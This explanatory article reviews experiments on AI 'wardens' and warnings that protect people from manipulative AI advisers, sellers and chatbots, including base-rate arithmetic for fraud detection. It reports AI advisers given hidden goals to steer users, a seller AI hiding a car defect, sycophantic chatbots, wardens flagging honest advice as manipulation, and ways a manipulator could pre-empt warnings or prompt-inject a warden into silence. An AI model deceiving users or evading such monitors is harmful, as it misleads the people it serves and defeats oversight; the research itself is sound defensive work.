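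Ellen's call would meet several of these conditions, but so might her son's panicked one, and the warden can't phone the bank to check.

### Four decisions with an AI adviser

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 120 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some had a warden throughout and the others never had one. Everyone made four decisions, discussing each with an AI adviser in a chat of 9 to 11 turns. Two of the four advisers, chosen at random, were honest, and the other two had a hidden goal. The manipulative advisers ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the warden on the older, weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

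Without a warden, the manipulator got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time. With one, it succeeded 30.4% of the time.

| Decision | What the manipulator wanted | Fall in its success with a warden | What the warden did to honest advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | A fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points | Made some users focus more on the worst case than on the best expected return |
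| File access | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points | Made users less willing to share a folder, though most offered something narrower |
| Board pitch | A bold plan that looked likely to pay less | 38 points | Moved users towards the better plan |
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 points | Mistook discussion of trade-offs for steering |

The fall for the hiring decision was not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, each figure in the table comes from comparing roughly 30 manipulated conversations with a warden to 30 without one, so it could be off by about 25 points either way. The hiring result is compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as in the other three decisions.

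Still, hiring could plausibly be harder for the warden. A website project obviously doesn't need someone's entire home directory, and anyone can calculate the expected return on a fund. Choosing between two job candidates depends more on judgement, so the warden has less to check the adviser's claims against.

Some of the remaining 30.4% probably wasn't due to manipulation. A few people would have chosen the bold plan anyway, and the experiment had no group that decided without an adviser.

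The researchers also tested whether the manipulator did better with information about its target. In one of each participant's two manipulative chats, they gave it the participant's personality scores and answers to questions about chatbots, programming and investing. This made no significant difference in any scenario, but the estimates ranged from 19 points worse in hiring to 20 points better in the board pitch, so a larger experiment might well find an effect. Personality scores are also much less useful to a fraudster than Ellen's last two card purchases, which made her caller sound like her bank when it read them out.

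### Warnings about honest advisers

When the adviser was honest, the warden reduced good outcomes by 8.6 percentage points. A good outcome meant the participant made the right choice for the task, such as hiring the stronger candidate.

Two of the warden's notes about the investment decision show how this can happen. The best fund for the participant was Anchor, and a manipulative broker kept pushing another, Harbor. The warden correctly told the participant to "stick to your calculations on Expected Value", which favoured Anchor. But when an honest broker recommended Anchor to someone else, the warden warned that a leading question was "designed to guide your response".

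The warden flagged steering in both cases, but an honest adviser who thinks one option is better will also steer. With the board pitch, it also flagged one adviser for pushing the bold plan and an honest one for pointing out the plan's problems. In hiring, it flagged an honest adviser for raising doubts about a candidate just after the user chose that candidate, which is when a good colleague would raise them.

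A better warden might first identify which option suits the user, then warn only if the adviser is pushing a different one. The existing warden evidently did this in the first investment note. Wachowiak and colleagues plan to reduce false alarms by improving the instructions or training models for the task.

The 8.6-point average includes an improvement in the board pitch, so the losses in hiring and investment were larger. It also counts people who refused to share a folder but offered to upload the files the adviser needed, which is arguably good security practice. Whether a 35-point gain against manipulators is worth this loss depends on how common manipulators are, and in this experiment they were half of all advisers.

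Participants rated the warden 3.9 out of 5 on average for trust and 3.8 for reliability and competence. They gave these ratings before the researchers explained which advisers had been honest, so the ratings don't show that participants could tell the warden's good notes from its bad ones.

### Weak wardens against strong manipulators

To test many more combinations, Wachowiak and colleagues built a benchmark called COAX-Bench, in which another AI model takes the user's place. In one of its 14 scenarios, a sales representative tries to sell a charity a $1,200 subscription when the $700 one is enough. In another, a consultant with a hidden $2 million incentive argues for replacing a team of 15 people with automation.

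The researchers varied the manipulator, the target and the warden across 16,212 simulated conversations. In the main set of 9,408, manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one, but the warden also reduced good outcomes with honest advisers by 14.8 percentage points. It prevented about 1.5 points of manipulation for each point of good outcomes lost, a worse ratio than in the human experiment, where it prevented about four.

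The warden sent more than twice as many high-risk notes when the adviser was manipulative as when it was honest. But medium-risk notes were 15 points more common with honest advisers, so a medium-risk note was, if anything, evidence that the adviser was honest. Sending only the high-risk notes might cut false alarms considerably, but it would also remove whatever protection the medium-risk notes gave. The researchers didn't test this version.

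The main set used seven families of models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. In each family, the strongest model played the manipulator and the weakest played the target. The warden could be either of those models or one in between in strength.

| Warden | Manipulator's success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (same model as the target) | 13.5% |
| Middle | 12.8% |
| Strong (same model as the manipulator) | 10.8% |

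Strong wardens did significantly better than weak ones, but only by 2.7 points. Having any warden made a much bigger difference. Wachowiak and colleagues find this encouraging for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

A second set of 6,804 conversations tested this more severely. It paired the three most successful manipulators, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, with three of the most easily swayed targets, and used the weakest model in each family as the warden. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B struck the best balance between stopping manipulation and leaving honest advice alone. Gemma 3 4B is a Google model with four billion parameters, small enough that it could plausibly run on a phone.

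A weak warden helps even though it is the same model as the target and can't know more or reason better. This is because the warden only has to look for manipulation, while the target has to keep up its side of the conversation.

If that is the reason, telling the target to look for manipulation should provide some of the same protection. The researchers tried a prompt that told the target to watch for urgency, flattery and similar tactics, and to delay a decision if it was unsure. The prompt worked fairly well, although several wardens did better. So a good part of the protection probably comes from making the target suspicious, which even a weak model can do.

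The human experiment had no equivalent group that was only advised to be careful, so some of the 35-point fall may have come from having a security adviser on screen, whatever it wrote. Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate the effects of the warden's presence, its alerts and its advice.

### Full explanations and bare alerts

Another set of simulations compared the warden's usual notes with a fixed notice that the conversation was risky. The manipulator's success was 23 points lower with the usual notes than with the fixed notice. Wachowiak and colleagues conclude that a warden should explain its warnings and recommend what to do.

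A full note both explains the tactic and gives advice, so this comparison can't show which one helps. One way to find out would be to test notes that only explain against notes that only advise. The difference matters for the user's independence, because a user who just follows the advice now depends on the warden instead of the other AI, whereas understanding the explanation lets them judge whether the warden is right.

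The result also comes only from AI targets, which read every word they receive. A person in a hurry may skip a long note, as DISARM's early users skipped its side panel. A bare alert might also help a person more than it helps a model, because it could make someone like Ellen stop and ring her son.

### When the user's own agent does the dealing

AI targets are imperfect stand-ins for people, but they are a fairly direct test of what happens when people send AI agents to deal with other agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), for example, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, without checking with them before each deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

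Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people's agents used a smaller model. Stronger agents sold the same items for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price in the market was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people rated the weaker agents' deals as equally fair.

Anthropic didn't set up this market to be adversarial. But if people don't notice that their agent got a poor deal from an ordinary negotiator, they probably won't notice that a manipulator deceived it, so a guardian may be the only one able to object.

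Better instructions may not be enough to protect a weak agent. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

Deception between agents can be very effective. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had pairs of AI assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. An assistant told to negotiate fairly got its user's preferred slot in 2.7% of runs, while one told to deceive got it in 69.7%. The other assistant had no guardian, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would solve the problem.

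A guardian for agents also has to avoid making them too suspicious to agree to anything. Anthropic is considering how wary its agents should be of the agents they negotiate with, and wants them to be sceptical without becoming paranoid, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) in *AI帮你讨价还价？*. The 14.8-point loss with honest advisers in COAX-Bench suggests that this balance is difficult to achieve.

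### A monitor for a car buyer

*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest independent test of a weak guardian. An AI seller offered an AI buyer a used car for $12,600. The seller had information that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace, and was instructed to hide this. A small model with about two billion parameters monitored the seller and alerted the buyer when it detected concealment.

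In one pairing, a buyer with 27 billion parameters faced a seller with 235 billion. The buyer walked away in about 8% of negotiations without the monitor and 41% with it. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition, so a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The alerts were less useful to a weaker buyer. A buyer as small as the monitor still made a deal with the large seller more than half the time. Even when alerts brought the price down, many buyers paid much more than a car with a failing transmission was worth. They had been warned that something was wrong but couldn't use the warning to make a good counter-offer.

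This may explain why weak targets did so much better in COAX-Bench. There, the target chose from a short list of actions, such as granting or denying access, and the warden's note suggested what to do. In a negotiation, the buyer has to work out a fair price and hold out for it. A weak guardian may be enough when the user can refuse, but not when the user has to bargain.

Coffey and colleagues' monitor also had an advantage over the warden because it could read the seller's private reasoning. Ellen's guardian couldn't read the private reasoning of a caller's AI system. Every seller in the experiment was hiding the defect, so the results don't show how many honest sales the monitor would have spoiled. The researchers checked 60 alerts and judged 50 correct, but that share would probably be lower in a market where most sellers were honest.

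### Easy conditions for the warden

The participants in the human experiment were probably more receptive to the warden than most people would be. Their average age was just under 30, and the researchers admitted only people whose earlier work on Prolific had all been approved. Such people are used to reading on-screen instructions carefully. The experiment is decent evidence that the warden can recognise manipulation, but weaker evidence that an ordinary user would read its notes and act on them.

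Participants also had no savings at risk. This could have inflated the manipulator's success, since some people may have gone along with the adviser because they didn't care about the outcome. It also made the warden's advice easier to follow. Ellen believes she'll lose £8,000 if she listens to a guardian that tells her not to pay, so a fall of 35 points is probably too much to expect from her.

Half of the advisers were manipulative, so participants had good reason to read the warnings. Someone who had received only mistaken warnings for months might have stopped reading them.

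The chats were also short enough for the warden to read in full each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warden would work against a companion chatbot that manipulates its user over months. For that, a warden would at least need some memory, like the running summaries in Adnan and colleagues' scam detector.

The AI targets' obedience is a more serious problem for the claim about weak guardians. In three of the four scenarios that people also faced, AI targets followed the warden's advice against manipulators much more closely than people did; the exception was the investment decision. If a target obeys almost any warning, a strong warden's better arguments make little difference, and a weak warden looks nearly as good. The gap between strong and weak wardens could be wider with people, who are harder to convince.

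The human experiment tested only one warden against one manipulator, and the two models were a single generation apart, so it supports only the claim that a somewhat weaker guardian can protect people from a stronger manipulator. The evidence that a much weaker guardian can do so comes only from tests with AI targets.

Nobody appears to have repeated Wachowiak and colleagues' human experiment or published a reply to it. The same team found a similar effect in earlier simulations, reported on a page called *ERA Social Warden* from ERA, the research fellowship that supported the work. Over 2,259 runs, the manipulator's success rate fell from about 51% to 10%. The page describes this as a reduction of about 95%, which seems to refer to the odds of success. The success rate fell by about 80%.

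Independent evidence from people partly supports the warden result. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment with AI Watchdog, the most effective type of warning reduced the share of people who followed manipulative recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. That reduction is about half as large as the one with the warden, though the tasks and warnings were different.

### Manipulators that expect a guardian

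The manipulator in *LLM Wardens* apparently had no direct information that a warden was advising the user. Its published instructions are to be persuasive and natural and don't mention a warden, and it never received the warden's notes. Only the user's replies could have indicated that someone was giving advice.

A manipulator that expected a warden could avoid obvious appeals to guilt and urgency, which are on the warden's list of warning signs. It could also prepare the user for a warning, as Ellen's caller prepared her for a failed name check. For example, a manipulative adviser might mention early that security tools often flag it for comparing two options. The warden's first note would then make the adviser look honest, because the adviser had predicted it.

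Because the warden reads everything in the chat, a manipulator could even write to it directly and tell it to stay silent. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, has already appeared in negotiations between AI agents. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 such negotiations, according to ifeng, and in one, an agent tried to use prompt injection to get private information out of its opponent.

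In one condition, Coffey and colleagues did tell the seller that a monitor might be reading its messages and reasoning. The warning didn't help the seller. The buyer walked away from 56 of 100 negotiations, up from 41, and the monitor flagged about as many deceptions as before. In some cases, the seller gave up and admitted that it had lied. But the seller had no chance to practise evading the monitor, and it couldn't easily hide from one that read its private reasoning.

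Practising against a guardian seems to help an attacker more than knowing about it. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) tested several defences for AI decision-makers and found that most of them worked less well once the attacker could adapt to them. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) found that a guard for AI agents still gave substantial protection after attackers adapted, though the amount varied greatly with the kind of attack. Neither paper tested a warden advising a person, so they don't show how much of the 35-point fall would remain after attackers adapted.

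Weak guardians are especially vulnerable to manipulators that adapt to them. A warden built from a small public model and published instructions is cheap and private, but a manipulator's operator can run an exact copy and rehearse against it even more easily than against a phone's detector. COAX-Bench found only small differences between weak and strong wardens, but none of its manipulators had a chance to rehearse, so the result doesn't rule out this vulnerability.

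## Warnings shown inside a chatbot conversation

Wachowiak and colleagues tested only one kind of warning on people. Other researchers have varied when the warning appears, how much it reveals and whether the user has to respond.

### A barking dog and a week in Paris

Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 Americans to plan a week in Paris with a chatbot, then use it to research a work presentation on the pros and cons of social media. The researchers instructed the chatbot to manipulate the user at five fixed points in each task. It complimented the user's taste, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in a topic the user hadn't raised, or encouraged something harmful, such as putting clients' names in the presentation. After each of these messages, the participant made a choice, and the researchers counted how often people chose what the chatbot was pushing.

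In the clearest example, participants chose between two hotels. The chatbot described one warmly in two or three sentences, calling it "a boutique gem", and gave the other a single plain sentence. Both hotels were real, and participants could look them up on Google. The one the chatbot favoured had lower ratings and cost more.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups:

| Group | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer |
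| --- | --- |
| No guardian | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five tactics before the chat | 60.0% |
| The same briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warning when the guardian detected manipulation, which the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| The same warning, but the user had to type a reply to continue | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference compared with no guardian. In that group, 13% of people chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% with no guardian.

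Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the written reply would work best, because making people stop and think has reduced over-reliance on AI in some one-off decisions. They suggest that typing a reply may use up attention that people need for judging the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention or mental effort. Participants could also type anything, so some may have entered a word or two and moved on.

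The results don't establish that the written reply made the warning less effective. The dismissable warning did about 9 points better, but the margin of error is about 10 points either way, based on a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations.

The briefings may also work better than their separate results suggest. Each briefing group narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.073), and the two groups had almost the same result. Pooling them gives a fall of about 12 points compared with no guardian, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The researchers didn't plan that comparison, so it is only suggestive, but the experiment doesn't show that briefings are ineffective.

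It's also unclear how much of the 18-point fall was protection from manipulation. For eight of the ten manipulative messages, participants accepted or declined a suggestion. They followed the chatbot most often after flattery, 77% of the time, but someone who accepts a sensible suggestion that comes with a compliment hasn't obviously made a mistake. A warning that made people decline more suggestions of every kind would also have produced a fall. The hotel result is more convincing because the favoured hotel was worse on both price and ratings.

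### Resisting without noticing

Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted ones. People who got the dismissable warning flagged 4.3% of the scripted messages, about the same as the 3.7% flagged by people with no guardian. Afterwards, everyone rated how much manipulation had been present, from 1 to 7. The average was 3.1 with the dismissable warning and 3.5 with no guardian, which isn't a significant difference.

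The warning changed what people chose, but they didn't report measurably more manipulation. The flags are weak evidence of what people noticed, because a user has little reason to flag a message that a cartoon dog has just warned them about. The ratings are harder to dismiss. Perhaps some people thought the dog was wrong but still took a second look at the hotels. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small increase in awareness.

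Noticing a tactic didn't reliably help people resist it either. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories more often than any other tactic, but they still accepted 73% of the suggestions that followed. Trust may matter more. People who trusted AI more tended to follow the chatbot more often and report less manipulation, although the researchers measured trust after the chat, so the chat itself could have affected it.

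These results are a reason to judge a guardian by what its users do, because a survey of what they noticed would have shown no benefit from this one. The results are also a reason for caution. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call such a guardian "a second layer of persuasion" and want independent auditors to check it, since a dishonest operator could use the same kind of prompt to steer people.

### Labels taken from the manipulator's own plan

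Smith and colleagues tested DISARM on 488 American adults. Each participant rated, from 0 to 100, how true they thought eight statements were, then chose a topic they were unsure about and asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as nudging someone who asked about managing their money towards risky decisions. After sending seven to ten messages, the participant rated the statement on that topic again.

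About half of the participants had DISARM, which showed them a compulsory notice after the chatbot's third reply, followed by a short tutorial. A tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. If the user clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might affect the reader and described the hidden goal it might serve. Users could also open a summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label.

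People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval, adjusted for topic, is about 8 to 16 points.

Some of the difference may come from what people were willing to report, since someone who has just read a summary of a chatbot's attempts to manipulate them may not want to admit that the attempts worked. DISARM also affected people's plans less than their opinion of the chatbot. Compared with the other group, they rated the chatbot 0.85 standard deviations less ethical, and their intention to act on its advice was 0.52 standard deviations lower.

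Many participants didn't push back, even when they could see the tags. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that people with DISARM sent. About 40% went along with the conversation and 28% argued with the substance of the advice, but fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who went along more often also moved further towards the chatbot's goal. This correlation doesn't show that arguing back protects anyone, because people who were already persuaded had less reason to argue.

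Before writing each reply, the chatbot made a plan that selected at most one tactic and one hidden goal. DISARM took its labels from that plan, so it didn't have to detect anything, which was its biggest advantage. Smith and colleagues call this an "oracle" design and used it to test the warnings without also testing a detector. A real manipulator won't reveal its plan, so the experiment shows how DISARM might perform with a nearly perfect detector, which nobody has yet built.

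### Reading tactics from the text

Smith and colleagues tried labelling replies without the plan. Two of them separately labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies using only the text, and an AI classifier labelled them too. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

In the check on AI Watchdog's script, the two researchers each marked 47 of 150 messages as manipulative. They agreed on 90.7% of the messages. If they had picked their 47 at random, they would have agreed on about 57%, mostly messages that neither had marked. Kappa was therefore 0.78, meaning their agreement was 78% of the way from chance to perfect.

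For DISARM, agreement between the two researchers, measured by kappa, was only 0.35 to 0.49. Agreement between the researchers and the AI classifier was 0.01 to 0.11, little better than chance. Smith and colleagues abandoned the classifier.

AI Watchdog's classifier did far better, matching the script on about four messages in five, but it had an easier job. The chatbot had instructions to give one hotel several sentences and the other just one, and the classifier had instructions to look for that imbalance. DISARM's chatbot could choose from 17 tactics and backed off when the user resisted. Smith and colleagues had also made the chatbot subtler because people in their early trial found it too obvious.

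Some tactics are also easier to recognise than others. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), a study of messages between players of a strategy board game, found that AI models agreed closely with experts on compliments and apologies but less well on some other tactics. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students labelled mental manipulation in dialogues, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.43. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to identify but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

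Even giving a conversation a single overall score for manipulation can be difficult. DISARM's chatbot was based on one from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. Two trained people rated how manipulative 17 conversations from that paper were on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the same score to only six. However, an AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the human scores, so AI models aren't always as bad at this as DISARM's classifier was.

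A guardian may not need to identify the exact tactic. If it told Ellen that her caller was exploiting her fear when he was really exploiting her respect for the bank, the warning might still make her stop and think. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used an AI model to label appeals for charitable donations with 41 strategies. An expert reviewed 100 of the labels and accepted 84. In most of the others, the model had confused similar strategies, such as an emotional appeal and an appeal to empathy. The expert could have been swayed by seeing the model's answer first.

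Guardians that work from text can be useful, despite the failure of DISARM's classifier. In the warden experiment, the warden read only the visible chat and still cut the manipulator's success by more than half. But a guardian that has to guess the tactics and goals shouldn't be expected to match DISARM's result.

### Labels that stay the same throughout the chat

A fixed label needs no detector, so it is much easier to require by law. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. They recruited 2,800 people and analysed the results for 2,610. Each participant discussed a conflict from their own life, such as excluding someone, with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified.

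One group saw no label. The others had a banner above the chat that said one of the following:

- The chatbot was AI, not human.
- It was AI and might agree with the user "even when you are wrong".
- It might do so, and this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective. But they didn't significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

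Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give "a false sense of protection". They suggest flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the labels didn't reduce those feelings. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others while doubting that it flatters them.

The contrast between opinions and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The two flattery warnings lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was significant. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much, 0.08 and 0.09, but those reductions weren't significant. The researchers had decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and they couldn't rule that out for either flattery warning's effect on this belief.

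Still, all of these effects are small, so the labels clearly did little. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that a flattering chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict than one that didn't flatter them. But the label experiment had no group with an honest chatbot, so it can't show how much of that effect remained despite the labels.

### "Sponsored" labels on books

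Shopping is a more concrete test because people have to choose something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so these were no better or worse than the others on average. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

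Another group used the same kind of persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned them beforehand that it would promote some products and labeled those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points lower than without the warning and labels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the warning and labels could have reduced sponsored choices by as much as 12 points or not at all. The researchers designed the experiment to detect effects of about 10 points, and they tested the two groups a few weeks apart, which makes a small difference harder to interpret.

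The labels helped people notice the promotion. The researchers scored how accurately each person could name the promoted books, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero. The average score rose from 17.9% without labels to 35.1% with them, which is still low. Salvi and colleagues think participants may have noticed the label without connecting it to how the chatbot argued.

The chatbot's methods suggest another explanation. Its success was most strongly associated with describing the other books flatly or with caveats. A label on the sponsored book doesn't warn users that the chatbot is underselling the rest. Sometimes the chatbot even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. A guardian could be more useful if it told the user that the chatbot had found fault with every book except the sponsored one.

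### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Fixed notices can work if they reveal enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. They randomly assigned people to see no notice, a label saying the content was AI-generated, or that label plus the chatbot's actual instructions. The instructions included the position to argue for, the method to use and an order to hide its aim.

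People's support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label, so the label made practically no difference. With both the label and the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

The AI label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including those who saw no label, at least 98% said they had talked to an AI chatbot. This is a problem for the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels on written policy messages also had no significant effect on how far the messages changed people's views, even though nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

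Revealing the chatbot's instructions may also have made people resist good arguments. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of what people resisted may have been accurate information worth considering. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this drawback, noting that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people. The experiment measured how much people's views changed, not whether they became better informed.

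Like DISARM, the notice relied on inside knowledge, because the researchers had written the instructions it quoted. In practice, the chatbot's operator would have to supply them, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. That could work for a shop whose sales agent favours certain products, but Ellen's caller won't disclose his instructions. Her guardian would have to infer what he wants from what he asks her to do, which is easier once he has asked her to move her savings.

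### Specificity, timing and effort

The best evidence supports making warnings specific. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which had about 500 people in each group, the two notices differed only in what they revealed about the chatbot's purpose and methods. The warden simulations also support specific warnings, because detailed notes protected AI targets much better than a fixed notice of risk. The flattery banners were specific about the chatbot's general behaviour, but they couldn't include anything it had just told the user.

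The evidence that a warning should arrive at the moment of manipulation is weaker. AI Watchdog's dismissable warning did about 6 points better than the briefings, well within the margin of error. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 175 people per group, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 30. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice worked even though it appeared before the chat began, so the warning doesn't always have to come at that moment. But their chats lasted only two to six turns, and a user could easily forget a notice over a longer conversation.

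It also seems sensible to keep the user's effort low, though the evidence is thin. DISARM's early users mostly ignored its side panel, and AI Watchdog's compulsory reply didn't clearly help. Testing whether the reply really makes the warning 9 points less effective would take about 75 people per group.

DISARM can't settle any of these questions, because Smith and colleagues tested the opening notice, the tutorial, the tags, the explanations and the summary together. The opening notice may have produced most of the effect. If so, a much simpler guardian that doesn't identify individual tactics could do nearly as well. Smith and colleagues could have tested this by including a group that saw only the notice.

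Comparing results across the experiments is also risky. A warning that works when someone is choosing a hotel may fail when they are deciding whether to apologise to a friend. The outcomes differed too. The large effects in DISARM and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment were on stated beliefs, whereas Salvi and colleagues measured what people chose. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that disclosure often changes people's opinions of AI-generated content more readily than it changes what they select or share.

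### When a warning makes it feel safe to stay

Smith and colleagues worry that a guardian like theirs could become a "protective honeypot". A user who sees a tag under each manipulative reply may feel safe and keep talking when it would be best to leave. Their experiment couldn't test this because participants had to send at least seven messages.

Other experiments give mixed hints about whether warnings make people use a chatbot less. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr let people stop after two rounds, and those who had seen the chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who had seen no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0) and spent longer in the conversation. They also argued back more, so they may have stayed to disagree. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the flattery warnings made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

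Staying in a conversation is more dangerous when the manipulator can adapt. If Ellen's guardian labelled each of her caller's tactics but left her on the line, he would have more time to find one that worked. Smith and colleagues suggest that guardians should explain the manipulation and also offer ways out, such as starting a new conversation, switching to another assistant or asking a person. Google's call detector already puts an "End call" button in its alert. Ellen's caller wants £8,000 moved immediately, so that button would probably help her more than a good explanation of how he is exploiting her fear.

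## How many false alarms a guardian can afford

Ellen gets one call from a fake bank, but her guardian would also have to listen to calls from her dentist's receptionist, her son and her real bank. If it keeps interrupting those calls, she will have little reason to trust it when the fake bank calls. The number of false alarms she should accept depends on how rare manipulation is and on how much harm a false alarm or a missed manipulation would do her.

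### Precision depends on the base rate

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 calls are manipulative, and a guardian catches nine of them but also interrupts 5% of honest calls. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. It judges about 95% of all calls correctly, but only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

To work this out for any guardian, let r be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of manipulative interactions that set off an alarm) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of honest interactions that do). Then:

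precision = (r × d) ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The top line counts correct alarms and the bottom line counts all alarms. When manipulation is rare, it is easier to work with the ratio of correct alarms to false ones:

correct alarms ÷ false alarms = (r ÷ (1 − r)) × (d ÷ f)

In the example, d ÷ f is 18, so an alarm multiplies the odds of manipulation by 18, from 1:99 to 18:99. A guardian's maker can raise d ÷ f but has little control over r.

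### Half a billion payments a month

Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments, counted 521.3 million of these payments in March 2026 (*Payment Statistics March 2026*, 2026). Frontier Economics' figure of 34,700 scam payments a month would make about one payment in 15,000 a scam.

A detector that caught 90% of these scams and wrongly stopped 1% of honest payments would stop about 165 honest payments for every scam it caught. The table shows the results for lower false-alarm rates.

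| False-alarm rate | Honest payments stopped per month | Honest payments stopped per scam caught | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5.2 million | 165 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 521,000 | 17 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 52,000 | 1.7 | 38% |

The scam and payment figures come from different periods, and some victims never report a scam. But even if the true number of scams were twice the reported number, the detector with a 1% false alarm rate would still stop more than 80 legitimate payments for each scam.

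A 90% detection rate is also optimistic. One large bank told Frontier Economics that in 2025 it detected 53% of the value of attempted scam payments before they went through, after years of investment in software and staff.

Real fraud systems have false alarm rates far below 1%. In 2024, Pay.UK tested AI models from several companies on bank payments. *Pay.UK's Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud* (2024) reports that the models increased fraud detection by 40% on average, at a "5:1 false positive rate". This normally means five false alarms for each fraud found, or a precision of about 17%.

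If a system with that ratio caught 40% of the 35,000 monthly scam payments, it would also flag 70,000 honest ones. That is about one honest payment in 7,400, a false-alarm rate roughly 75 times lower than 1%, but the system would miss the other 60% of the scams.

The companies in the pilot published more flattering results. Visa (2024) said its model identified 54% of the fraudulent transactions that had got past the banks' systems, and could help save over £330 million a year. Financial IT's *Featurespace's Pilot with Pay.UK Again Demonstrates the Potential for National Payments Systems* (2024) gives 43% for Featurespace, another of the companies, at the same 5:1 ratio. Visa ran its model on historic transactions, so nobody contacted the customers to see whether they would have stopped the payments. Its savings figure is about 54% of the £600 million it says Britain loses each year, so Visa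 seems to have assumed banks would stop nearly every fraud the model flagged.

A guardian on Ellen's phone would probably struggle to match the 5:1 ratio from payment data alone, because it would see only her own payments, while Visa analysed more than half of a year's transfers between UK bank accounts. However, the guardian might also hear the call. Very few honest callers tell someone to lie to their bank, so an alarm triggered only by that instruction could have a very low false-alarm rate, but it would miss every fraudster who didn't give the instruction.

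A guardian can also raise the base rate by checking only the riskier payments. Suppose one payment in ten goes to a new payee, and those include every scam payment. A detector that checked only those payments, with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, would stop about 17 honest payments per scam instead of 165. In practice it would miss some scam payments, because romance fraudsters often get several payments from the same victim, and the payee may no longer count as new after the first.

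### Barking at honest messages

AI Watchdog's false-alarm rate was much higher than 1%. In the group that could dismiss its warnings, each person saw 28 chatbot messages, 10 of which the researchers had scripted to be manipulative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that the classifier missed an average of 1.27 of those 10 and raised an average of 4.07 alarms on the other 18. Its detection rate was therefore 87% and its false-alarm rate was 23%.

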